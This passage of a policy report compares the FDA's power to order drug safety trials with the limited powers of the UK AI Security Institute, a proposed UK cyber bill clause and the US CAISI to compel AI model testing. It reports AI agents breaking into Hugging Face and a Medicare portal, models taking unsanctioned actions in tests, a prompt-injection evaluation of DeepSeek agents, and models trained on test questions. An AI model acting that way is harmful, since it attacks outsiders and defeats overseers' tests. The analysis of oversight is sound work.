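| Advair, children | 27 | 21 | 1.29 (0.73–2.27) | 2.7 |
| Three adult trials combined | 116 | 105 | 1.10 (0.85–1.44) | none |

Every trial met its limit, though Dulera's did so only narrowly. None of the adult trials reached 88 serious events, because patients had fewer than the planners had assumed.

Because the trials shared a design, their results could be combined to estimate the risk more precisely, as the combined row shows. On its own, AstraZeneca's trial could not rule out a 60% increase in risk, and Merck's could not rule out a 90% increase. Together, the three adult trials made any increase above 44% unlikely. They did not prove that there was no increase, and the FDA noted that the individual trials had not been designed to do so.

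Busse and colleagues, the members of the joint oversight committee, included Novartis's 823 patients and reached almost the same figure, a relative risk of 1.09 (interval 0.83 to 1.43). When they counted only patients who had taken at least one dose, the estimate rose to 1.24 (interval 0.94 to 1.65), which is less reassuring but still compatible with no effect.

The trials provided less evidence about death, the outcome that had started the controversy. Among 36,010 patients, Busse and colleagues counted two asthma-related deaths and three intubations, in four people. Both deaths were in the group taking a LABA. The FDA's earlier analyses, which relied heavily on SMART, had suggested a death rate of 0.06% over six months, or about 22 deaths among this many patients. Two deaths are too few to compare the treatments, but the low number does show that the danger to any one patient was very small.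 The estimate for black patients was also close to no effect, at 1.08, but its interval of 0.58 to 2.01 did not quite exclude a doubling.

The combination also reduced the share of patients who had an asthma attack serious enough to need steroid tablets or similar treatment, hospital admission or an emergency visit, to about 9.8%, compared with 11.7% on the steroid alone.

The FDA stopped requiring a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about asthma-related death on inhalers that combine a LABA with a steroid. It kept the warning on products that contain only a LABA. The change also applied to two combination inhalers that none of the five trials had tested: GSK's Breo Ellipta, which uses a different LABA and went on sale after the trials had begun, and Teva's AirDuo, which the FDA approved in January 2017. Evidence from related drugs justified removing their warnings, just as it had justified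 the burden on each company. Teva had run none of the trials, so it benefited from its competitors' spending.

### When a company refuses or falls behind

The FDA can order a trial without the company's agreement, though the company can contest the order. Under the 2011 guidance, the company first discusses the design with the agency's reviewers, proposes a timetable and revises its trial plan in response to their comments. If it still objects, it can appeal through the agency's dispute procedure to officials above the division that imposed the requirement.

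After that, the timetable is legally binding. The company must report periodically on how many patients it has enrolled and any difficulties it has met. If it misses a date, it violates the statute unless it shows good cause, and the FDA decides what counts as good cause. The FDA's draft guidance on that question, *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2023), is labeled "Not for implementation". The agency measures progress against the original schedule, so a company cannot make a late trial appear on time by moving its deadlines.

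According to the 2011 guidance, the FDA could at that time fine a company up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $1 million for all violations in one proceeding. If the company did not correct the violation within 30 days of a notice, the fine doubled every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in total.

These fines are small for a large drug company. One of the adult asthma trials had 11,700 patients, so a $10 million fine comes to about $855 per patient, which is probably less than it costs to treat and follow a patient for six months. A company that faced only the fine might reasonably pay it instead of running the trial.

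The heavier penalty is in the first paragraph of section 355(o). A company that violates a requirement may not put the drug on the interstate market. The FDA can also treat the drug as misbranded, which is a separate offence. These powers restore much of the leverage the agency had before approval, but a ban, unlike refusing a new drug, would take away a product that patients already depend on. The FDA has milder options, including a warning letter, and states that it intends to act against companies that fail to conduct required studies on time.

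All the final reports on the asthma trials were due in June 2017. GSK submitted its adult trial report in January 2016 and its children's trial report that May. AstraZeneca also submitted its report in May 2016, so all three were more than a year early. According to Lim, Merck submitted its report in September 2017, about three months late. Results from all the companies can't be combined until the last one reports. The FDA changed the labels in December 2017, six years and eight months after it announced the trials and 14 years after GSK stopped SMART.

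### Joint studies in Europe

EU medicines law addresses shared concerns more directly, but with less force. Authorities can oblige a company to run a safety study of a medicine already on sale. If the same concern applies to several companies' products, the authorities must consult the EU's expert committee on drug safety and then "encourage" the companies to run a joint study. Article 10a of Regulation 726/2004 sets this out for medicines authorised across the EU, and Article 22a of Directive 2001/83 for those authorised by individual countries.

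The European Commission's 2023 proposal to replace both laws would keep cooperation between competitors voluntary, but a company that declined could still face an order to study its own product.

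## The UK AI Security Institute: access by agreement

The FDA could order the asthma trials because Congress had given it that power by statute. By contrast, ministers set up AISI in 2023 as a team inside a government department, and Parliament has never passed an Act that defines AISI's job or gives it authority over AI companies.

British ministers and their officials can generally do anything a private person could lawfully do, including hiring researchers, signing agreements, paying for software and publishing what they learn. But they cannot make anyone hand over property or papers unless the law gives them that right. An English court established this in 1765, in *Entick v Carrington*, when it ruled against the king's messengers, who had searched a writer's house and taken his papers with only a minister's warrant. AISI may therefore ask any developer for a model, but it would need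 new legislation to insist, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

It is unclear which department AISI now belongs to. The government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2026, but AISI's website still gave that department as its home in late November, when AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Science policy has moved to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but there are signs that AISI has moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The Cabinet Office announced a senior appointment at AISI in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI's director gave evidence at a parliamentary hearing in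 October alongside officials from both departments (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). Which department AISI belongs to makes little difference to its powers, because neither has a law for frontier AI that AISI could use.

### How AISI gets its models

Developers give AISI access to their models, usually before release. The practice grew out of Britain's November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. By its own count, AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say this testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities.

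The public knows little about the terms. The government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such documents normally create no legal obligations, and these describe broad aims, such as sharing information about security risks. They don't specify how many days before release AISI should receive a model, or which safeguards the developer will switch off. AISI's reports on individual tests are more informative. In the July test that went wrong, for example, AISI had versions of the models without the filters that normally block hacking, which no ordinary customer could have obtained.

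In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Anthropic said that only a group of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI would not get these models before the US authorities had tested them.

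According to Politico, the reason was that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own tests. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that the companies were American and that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models.

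The administration then reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that US developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, at least 32 days even if Anthropic handed it over on the day of the Telegraph's report.

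The reversal gave AISI no legal rights. American developers can now cooperate with it without annoying their own government, but they can still refuse. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, calls the arrangement a system of patronage that depends on the goodwill of the companies and, officials suspect, of Washington.

### When a developer declines, delays or disagrees

If a developer declines, AISI can wait until the model goes on general sale and test it as a paying customer. The developer's safeguards would still be on, so AISI would learn how the product behaves but much less about what the underlying model can do. The company could also close the account if the testing broke its terms of use. AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 this way, because the model was available only to US organisations. A refusal matters much less for open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi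 K3, as long as the company keeps publishing the weights.

A developer that sends AISI its model two days before launch breaks no law, but AISI must then choose between rushing the test and getting a result after people have started using the model. By contrast, a drug company that misses a deadline for a required trial breaks the law unless it can show good cause.

A developer can also release a model in which AISI has found something alarming. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, but this had no legal effect on Astra's release. AISI published the result and was free to warn ministers, but it could not make OpenAI repeat the test, fix the behaviour or delay the release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among the weaknesses of voluntary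 cooperation, which does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

Publishing results puts pressure on a company because customers and journalists read them. But AISI depends on the same company for access to its next model, and a developer that dislikes what AISI publishes can become slower to share. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a report for this reason, but the incentive exists, and a legal right of access would weaken it.

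### One test for every developer

AISI needs no legal trigger to run the test in the sample requirement. It can act on a real incident, a simulation or a hunch, and design the test as it likes. But it has no power to order a developer to run the test, so it would have to do all the testing itself, on whatever models it could get access to.

The work would be manageable. AISI managed 122 runs in July, but the five models with a clean record had only about nine runs each, which is too few to clear a model. Suppose a model misbehaves as often as Mythos 5 did, in nine runs out of 43, so that it gets through any single run cleanly with a probability of 34/43. If the runs are independent, its chance of getting through nine in a row is:

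(34/43)⁹ ≈ 0.12

So a model that had problems as often as Mythos 5 would show none about one time in eight. With 20 runs, the chance falls below 1%. This calculation doesn't hold if the runs affect one another, as some did in July. Running 20 tests on one model from each of the seven developers that the sample requirement has to reach would take 140 runs, slightly more than AISI did in July. Measuring small differences between companies would take many more, but AISI could easily do a first check for a serious problem.

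AISI could test Moonshot's models through their published weights, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for as long as those companies chose to take part. It could test a model that a company keeps for its own use, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, only if the company offered it. A developer that had already seen bad results internally would have the most to lose from a common test, and so the best reason to stay out. The published comparison could therefore omit the models that most needed testing.

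AISI could also ask the companies to run the test themselves. It has built Inspect, a free and open-source program for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI could write the test in Inspect and send every developer the same code, with the limits on time and computing already set. This would solve most of the problem of describing a test precisely enough for others to repeat it. A company that ignored the request would face no penalty.

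### Two years of promises

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After the party won, the King's Speech, in which a government announces its planned laws, repeated the aim more cautiously. Keir Starmer's government planned a short bill that would have required companies to submit their models for testing before release and given AISI the power to test them, but it never introduced the bill.

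An MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. Answering for the department in July 2025, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". She did not mention AISI or powers for it.

Under that approach, a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator deals with AI in banks. This makes sense for products that do one job, but it does not help much with the incidents of 2026, most of which happened while companies or their contractors were testing models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had used them for anything a British regulator supervises.

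Those incidents raised the question again. By September 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attended cabinet. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Narayan told MPs about the summer's events, including AISI's own (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He said AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

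Narayan (2026) avoided committing himself, telling Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described the government as unable to agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, Narayan (2026) went a little further, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary." He added that the government would not rely on law alone and praised AISI's expertise. He had opened with the four factory inspectors Britain appointed in 1833 to cover thousands of mills, arguing that laws achieve little unless the state has people able to enforce them. The comparison also suggests that those people need legal powers. Parliament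 gave the inspectors the right to enter any mill while it was working, whereas AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no right of entry.

Within days the government proposed adding a clause to its cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, as Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

### The committee's ten gaps

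The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in October and published its report on 18 November. It concluded that Britain leads the world in research on AI security but has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The second of the ten gaps it identified is the lack of statutory powers for model access.

Filling that gap alone would give a public body the power to test, which is less than the sample requirement needs. Several of the other gaps bear on the rest of it:

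- Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, so a law would have no agreed threshold for setting off a requirement.
- Controls on what companies do with models before release are too weak. This matters for research models like the one in the Hugging Face break-in.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. A rule that they must would resemble the FDA's approach to diabetes drugs, and a regulator could use it to call for a particular test.
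- The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, so it has no strong answer to a refusal.

The committee also wants mandatory incident reporting and independent verification of companies' safety claims. More broadly, it proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty would cover every developer, but would not by itself specify a test.

The committee's views on AISI favour giving any new compulsory powers to a different body. It stresses that AISI is not a regulator, wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI's work has depended on, and insists that decisions about acceptable risk belong to a government answerable to Parliament. Engineers at an AI company may also speak less freely to researchers who can fine their employer. And a separate regulator could hold AISI itself to rules on containing dangerous tests, which looks like a practical concern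 after AISI's agents targeted real people in July. The drawback is that a new regulator would have few technical experts at first. It would have to rely on AISI to design the tests it ordered and judge the results, so developers might see little difference between the two.

The government normally has two months to respond to a committee's report, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave some early answers when senior MPs questioned him on 30 November. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks. He suggested that these experts might work inside the AI companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of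 what one evaluator had published, and asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham said his proposals came from talks with the companies, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

For the time being, Burnham was relying on voluntary cooperation. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The government also announced £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services. More money would let AISI test more models, provided developers supplied them.

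### Would compulsion get more?

The case for leaving access voluntary rests mainly on AISI's record. It has tested dozens of models that developers had no legal duty to share, and developers have given it access that would be hard to specify in law, such as to early versions and models without their usual filters. A company under compulsion might provide only what the statute required, as late as it allowed. Ministers also worry about the economic effects. Clark's answer in 2025 was largely about encouraging rapid AI development and adoption, and a company that found British testing too burdensome could launch its models in Britain late or not at all.

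The events of September weaken the argument that goodwill is enough. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had fallen out with AISI. The White House asked the company to stop sharing, and no British law gave it a reason to refuse. If British law had required it to share, Anthropic could at least have told the White House that agreeing would break the law.

It is doubtful that this would have worked. The White House made a request this time, but earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stan. If the US had issued a similar order, a British statute would have left Anthropic to choose which country's law to break, and its headquarters and most of its staff are in the United States. Britain could most obviously threaten to keep a model off the British market, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale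 there. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond British jurisdiction. A compulsory power would therefore be less effective for the unreleased models that AISI most wants to see early than for models that companies want to sell in Britain.

Some of AISI's supporters would rather make it less dependent on early access. Dacombe wants Britain to rely on soft power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help build up the British firms that test AI systems, with the national accreditation service certifying those that meet its standards. They present this mainly as a chance for growth, but it would also help prepare for a requirement that covers every frontier developer, because a government that orders seven companies to run a test needs qualified outsiders to run it or check the results.

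The drug cases give some reason to doubt that compulsion destroys cooperation. After the FDA gained the power to order trials of drugs already on sale, the makers of the asthma drugs still worked with its staff and with one another to design the trials, though whether to run them was no longer negotiable. But the FDA could have taken their drugs off the American market, the largest in the world, and Britain has no market of that size to close to an AI company.

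## The UK cyber security bill: a proposed power over AI developers

The British government wrote the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill to protect hospitals, power companies and other essential services from cyberattacks and computer failures. In October 2026 it proposed adding a clause on AI. According to Smith, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models. The sample requirement depends on that last power, which no British body has today. But the bill regulates companies because British services depend on them, and this limits which developers the clause could reach.

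### Whom the bill covers

The bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations), which require large operators in energy, transport, water and health to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. Each sector has its own regulator. The Information Commissioner oversees digital services, which the *Information Commissioner's response to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) lists as cloud computing, online marketplaces and search engines. A company that sells access to a language model does not clearly fit any of those categories.

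The bill would extend the rules to more organisations. Data centres above a certain size would count as essential services, according to a speech in the Lords recorded by Westminster Brief. Companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances would too. Medium and large firms that run other organisations' IT would also have to comply.

For AI developers, the most important addition is the "critical supplier". The UK government says regulators will be able to designate the most important suppliers to essential and digital services, which would then have to meet mandatory security requirements. Under the bill as introduced in November 2025, a supplier had to meet four conditions:

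1. It supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regulator oversees.
2. It relies on computer networks or systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service that the organisation provides.
4. The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life in at least part of the country.

The conditions suit a company like Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. When criminals attacked its systems in June 2024, the hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments. The conditions suit an AI developer less well, because the sample requirement concerns agents that attack outsiders, and a model could do that while still serving its hospital customers well.

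### From announcement to clause in a week

The government explained its reasons before it published any wording. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement made on 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government could not leave it to AI companies alone to judge how dangerous their products are and to control them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control, in which AI systems evade human oversight, as a danger to hospitals and utilities. It warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments plan for.

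The government also wanted to learn from near misses. This made sense after a summer in which most of the known break-ins did little damage and some came to light months late. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that an OpenAI agent also got into Australia's Medicare portal, and that months passed before anyone detected and disclosed the break-in.

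The government proposed the clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from happening again. Smith describes a much broader power, with "very broad discretion" for the government and sanctions for companies that do not comply. Both accounts can be right, since investigators might well need to inspect the developer and run the model again to find out why an agent broke into a hospital's network. But a power to investigate incidents is narrower than a power to order tests whenever ministers are worried, and only the broader power would easily support the sample requirement.

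The bill was already far advanced. The Commons finished its main work on it on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee went through the text in September, according to UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Smith expected the Lords to debate the AI clause on 26 October.

The bill has not yet become law. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive royal assent. The article is about companies' duty to warn their customers and does not mention the AI clause, so it does not show whether the clause survived or in what form.

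More work would remain even after royal assent. Telecompaper reports that the government plans a consultation with industry and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act). For now, the government cannot use the clause to order a test from anyone.

### What could set off an order, and who would write it

The bill's existing definitions are a guide to what might count as a reason to act. They treat an event as an incident if it is capable of having an adverse effect, even if it has none. Some peers thought this too broad. One amendment in UK Parliament's amendment papers for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have limited the definition to events likely to have an adverse effect. Another, from Baroness Neville-Jones, would have stopped counting data centre incidents that merely "could have had" a significant impact.

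If the AI clause uses the broad definition, an agent that tries and fails to enter an energy company's network could trigger an order. GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks probably would not, because no real system was at risk. The US drug law avoids this problem by listing the evidence that the FDA may rely on. A British clause would need similar wording before ministers could cite a simulation, or another developer's incident, in an order to a developer.

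Smith gives the discretion to the government and the sanctions to "politicians", which suggests that a minister would hold the power. However, each sector's regulator decides which companies are critical suppliers. If the regulators also issued the orders, Ofgem might demand one test from a developer because of its energy customers, while Ofcom demanded another because of its data centre customers. A single minister could more easily send the same order to every developer.

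AISI would probably have to write the test, because the sector regulators have little experience evaluating frontier models. Under the October announcement, AISI is already working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving agents. An advisory role would give AISI no power of its own, which may suit people who want to keep it separate from the regulator.

A power to require testing may not include a power to choose the test. Inspectors under the NIS Regulations can already run tests or direct a regulated company to run them, but those tests mostly concern the security of the company's own systems, such as whether an intruder could get in. The sample requirement would need an order that also set the tasks, the number of runs, the computing limit and the scoring method. If the clause does not allow this, the later regulations might. Alternatively, ministers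 might describe the test in a code of practice and expect developers to follow it, much as drug companies followed the FDA's diabetes guidance.

Covering several developers would be possible but awkward, because the regulator would have to designate them one at a time and give each a chance to object. The FDA had to impose the asthma trials on each company separately, and still got four adult trials similar enough to combine. But those companies all already held American approvals for their drugs, whereas an AI developer would first have to qualify as a critical supplier.

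### An energy company, a data centre and a developer with neither

If a British energy company used an American developer's model to help balance supply and demand on its network, the energy regulator could reasonably conclude that a failure at the developer would threaten the power supply, and designate the developer. The regulator would struggle to do so if the company's staff used the model only to summarise meetings. Whether it could designate the developer may also depend on how the company buys the model. Many businesses get AI through a cloud provider, which would then be the direct supplier, and the original bill did not cover a supplier's supplier.

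Once the developer was in scope, the government could plausibly order it to test the model that the energy company uses. It would be harder to order tests of the developer's other models. For example, no energy company could have depended on the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Smith argues that the developer of an open-weight Chinese model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, could become a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre uses the model or builds on it. The original conditions would be hard to apply to such a developer. Data centres usually rent their machines to customers, who choose what to run on them. Moonshot may have no contract with those customers and may not know that they downloaded the model. If the company closed, their copies would keep working. To cover Moonshot, the new clause would have to treat publishing a model as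 a form of supply.

Even if it did, the order would go to Moonshot, a company in Beijing that might have no reason to comply. The government would do better to have AISI test the published weights, or to order a regulated British company that runs the model to test its own copy. Either test would show how the model behaves, but not what Moonshot already knows or anything about models it has not published.

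The critical-supplier route would not cover a developer with no customers among Britain's regulated organisations, however dangerous its models were. A developer could also avoid the route deliberately by no longer selling to hospitals and utilities, while still selling to everyone else in Britain. Novartis, by contrast, had to give up the American market for its drug to escape its asthma trial.

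### Reaching developers through their customers

The government has another plan that could cover more developers with less effort. It intends to set out in secondary legislation how regulated organisations must manage risks from their suppliers, for example through contract terms, security checks and plans for keeping services running. These rules could in principle bar these organisations from using an AI agent unless its developer had run a named test and shared the result.

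One rule would then apply to every developer that wanted those customers, including developers in China. The government would not have to designate anyone or send an order abroad, because the duty would fall on British organisations it already regulates. For this part of the market, the rule would work much like pre-market approval. The government has considered something similar. In August, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on a possible ban on essential services buying from risky vendors.

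A foreign company's refusal to be tested would harm British hospitals and utilities. They might lose a tool they relied on, such as one that helped them find weaknesses in their own systems. A developer that earned little from them might decide that the test was not worth the trouble. The rule would still not cover models that a developer kept for its own use.

### If a developer refuses

On paper, the bill's penalties are far heavier than the FDA's fines. The version introduced in 2025 allowed fines for serious breaches of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes £425 million:

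£17 million ÷ 0.04 = £425 million

A developer with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to £400 million, whereas the limit in the FDA's 2011 guidance was $10 million. If the AI clause follows the bill's general scale of fines, running the test would almost certainly cost less than refusing.

The NIS Regulations let companies appeal to an independent tribunal against penalties and enforcement notices, and the bill would let critical suppliers challenge their designation. If the same rights applied to the AI clause, a developer could argue that no essential service depended on its model, or that the test was unreasonable. Appeals protect companies from careless orders, but a single appeal could delay the whole comparison, as Merck's late report delayed the comparison of asthma drugs.

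Smith is right that the clause could apply to companies anywhere in the world, but a developer with no British staff, property or income could ignore a fine. American courts generally do not enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, and a Chinese court is hardly more likely to do so. A British court could act against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and against OpenAI and Anthropic, which have offices there.

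Companies may also ask who else would see their results. Telecompaper reports that the government has promised to limit international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain could therefore still share a worrying result with the United States and the European Union, whose regulators might be better placed to act on it.

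Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a blunter response. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that the centres use or deploy, in an AI emergency. Such an order could stop Kimi K3 in a British data centre without Moonshot's cooperation. It would not affect copies running abroad or produce any information about how the model behaves. The government would still need some kind of test to judge when an emergency had begun and whether it was safe to switch the system back on.

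### A late clause with the details to follow

Smith mainly objects to the process. The government added the clause a week before the expected Lords debate, at the last stage where members could make substantial amendments. Microsoft, Cloudflare, the campaign group PauseAI UK and others submitted written evidence when a Commons committee examined the bill in February, but they could not have commented on this power because the government proposed it eight months later.

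Smith predicted that the October debate would be the only real chance to examine the clause. This was slightly too pessimistic, because MPs also considered the Lords' amendments in November. But debates at that stage are usually short, and no committee of MPs takes evidence on the new text first. The government had promised on 12 October to work through the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. It proposed the clause seven days later, leaving most of that consultation until afterwards.

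Leaving the details to ministers is also a problem because Parliament can normally approve or reject secondary legislation but not amend it. Peers had worried about the bill's reliance on ministerial powers well before the AI clause appeared. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* includes a proposal from Lord Clement-Jones to remove a power that would let ministers rewrite the Act's rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny for a code of practice. The Lords committee that examines such powers had recommended a change in July.

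Parliament has good reason to keep the test itself out of the Act, because models change within months and a test written into law in 2026 could be useless by 2027. But the government could leave the test unspecified and still limit the grounds for ordering it, as the US drug law does. Similar limits in the British clause would answer much of the complaint about discretion without weakening the power.

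Smith also fears that the clause will make developers slower to release models in Britain, which depends on American and Chinese companies for the most capable ones. Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Muncaster, also warned against "heavy-handed regulation" but welcomed the government's interest in incident reporting. Baker thinks the success of mandatory reporting will depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the rules define an incident. Developers will need these details too before they can tell whether the government could order them to run a test.

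## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: agreements and borrowed powers

Five of the seven developers that the sample requirement has to reach (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) are headquartered in the United States, so an American order to run a test would avoid most of the enforcement problems a British one would face. But CAISI has no power to issue such an order. Like AISI, it tests models that companies agree to share, so another agency would have to use a different law to compel a test.

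### CAISI's place in government

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that began in 1901 as the national measurement laboratory. NIST calls itself non-regulatory. It writes standards on subjects ranging from clocks to encryption, but companies have to follow them only when a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

The Biden administration set up the center as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order on AI, according to NIST, and the Trump administration later renamed it. Congress has never passed a law establishing it, so it relies on NIST's general statutes. The most relevant, section 278h-1 of title 15 of the US Code, directs NIST to develop guidelines for trustworthy AI and lets it support measurement research and voluntary standards. Another law lets federal laboratories sign research agreements with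 companies. These laws allow the center to test a model that a company offers, but they don't require the company to offer one.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. The center has strong technical staff but only about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many people.

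### What the agreements give

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen on classified systems. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

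The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, as MeriTalk reported, and CAISI has renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said they "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). AISI uses the same form, which is normally non-binding. NIST did not say what legal form the three newer agreements take, though Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes them as building on voluntary ones.

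NIST's announcement mentions no minimum term, notice period or penalty for leaving. Some clauses, such as those protecting trade secrets, may well bind both sides. But a company that stopped sending models would at worst have broken a contract, and no statute lets NIST fine the company or keep its product off the market. A developer can therefore leave, or stay and deliver its models late.

Companies have reasons to take part. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that no developer wants it reported that it skipped federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, and that cooperating is the best way to prevent a compulsory regime. These incentives work best for companies that expect to do well in the tests, and are less likely to sway a developer that already suspects a problem.

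Meta is the most important American company missing from the May announcement, which also omits Mistral and Moonshot. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the older agreements also left out some frontier companies and did not provide for publishing results.

### Testing foreign models without an agreement

CAISI can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's consent. Its staff can download the files, run the model on their own computers and give it any tasks they like. They can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which would require the developer's help if the model were closed. The developer can't cut off their access or see what they are doing.

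In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it compared with several American models on the same tests. In one test, evaluators planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on the American models. CAISI was able to compare the developers' agents in this way without DeepSeek's cooperation.

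Tests of the downloaded files can make the commercial product look worse than it is, because the developer's own online service may use filters that the files lack.

### One test on seven developers' models

Like AISI, CAISI needs no legal trigger to run the test in the sample requirement. It could write a test for unauthorised actions and run it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under the agreements, and on the open-weight models of Moonshot and Mistral. It could test Meta's closed models only as an ordinary customer. It could not test models kept for internal use unless their developers offered them.

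NIST is also building the means to run common tests. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* on a system that grades models in selected areas using data that only the platform provides. Keeping test questions from developers matters because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability or restraint the test is meant to measure.

The public might never learn the outcome of a CAISI evaluation. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Developers' own safety reports contain little about CAISI's findings. OpenAI's report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

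CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a closed model, and it cannot make any developer run a test.

### What the White House added in 2026

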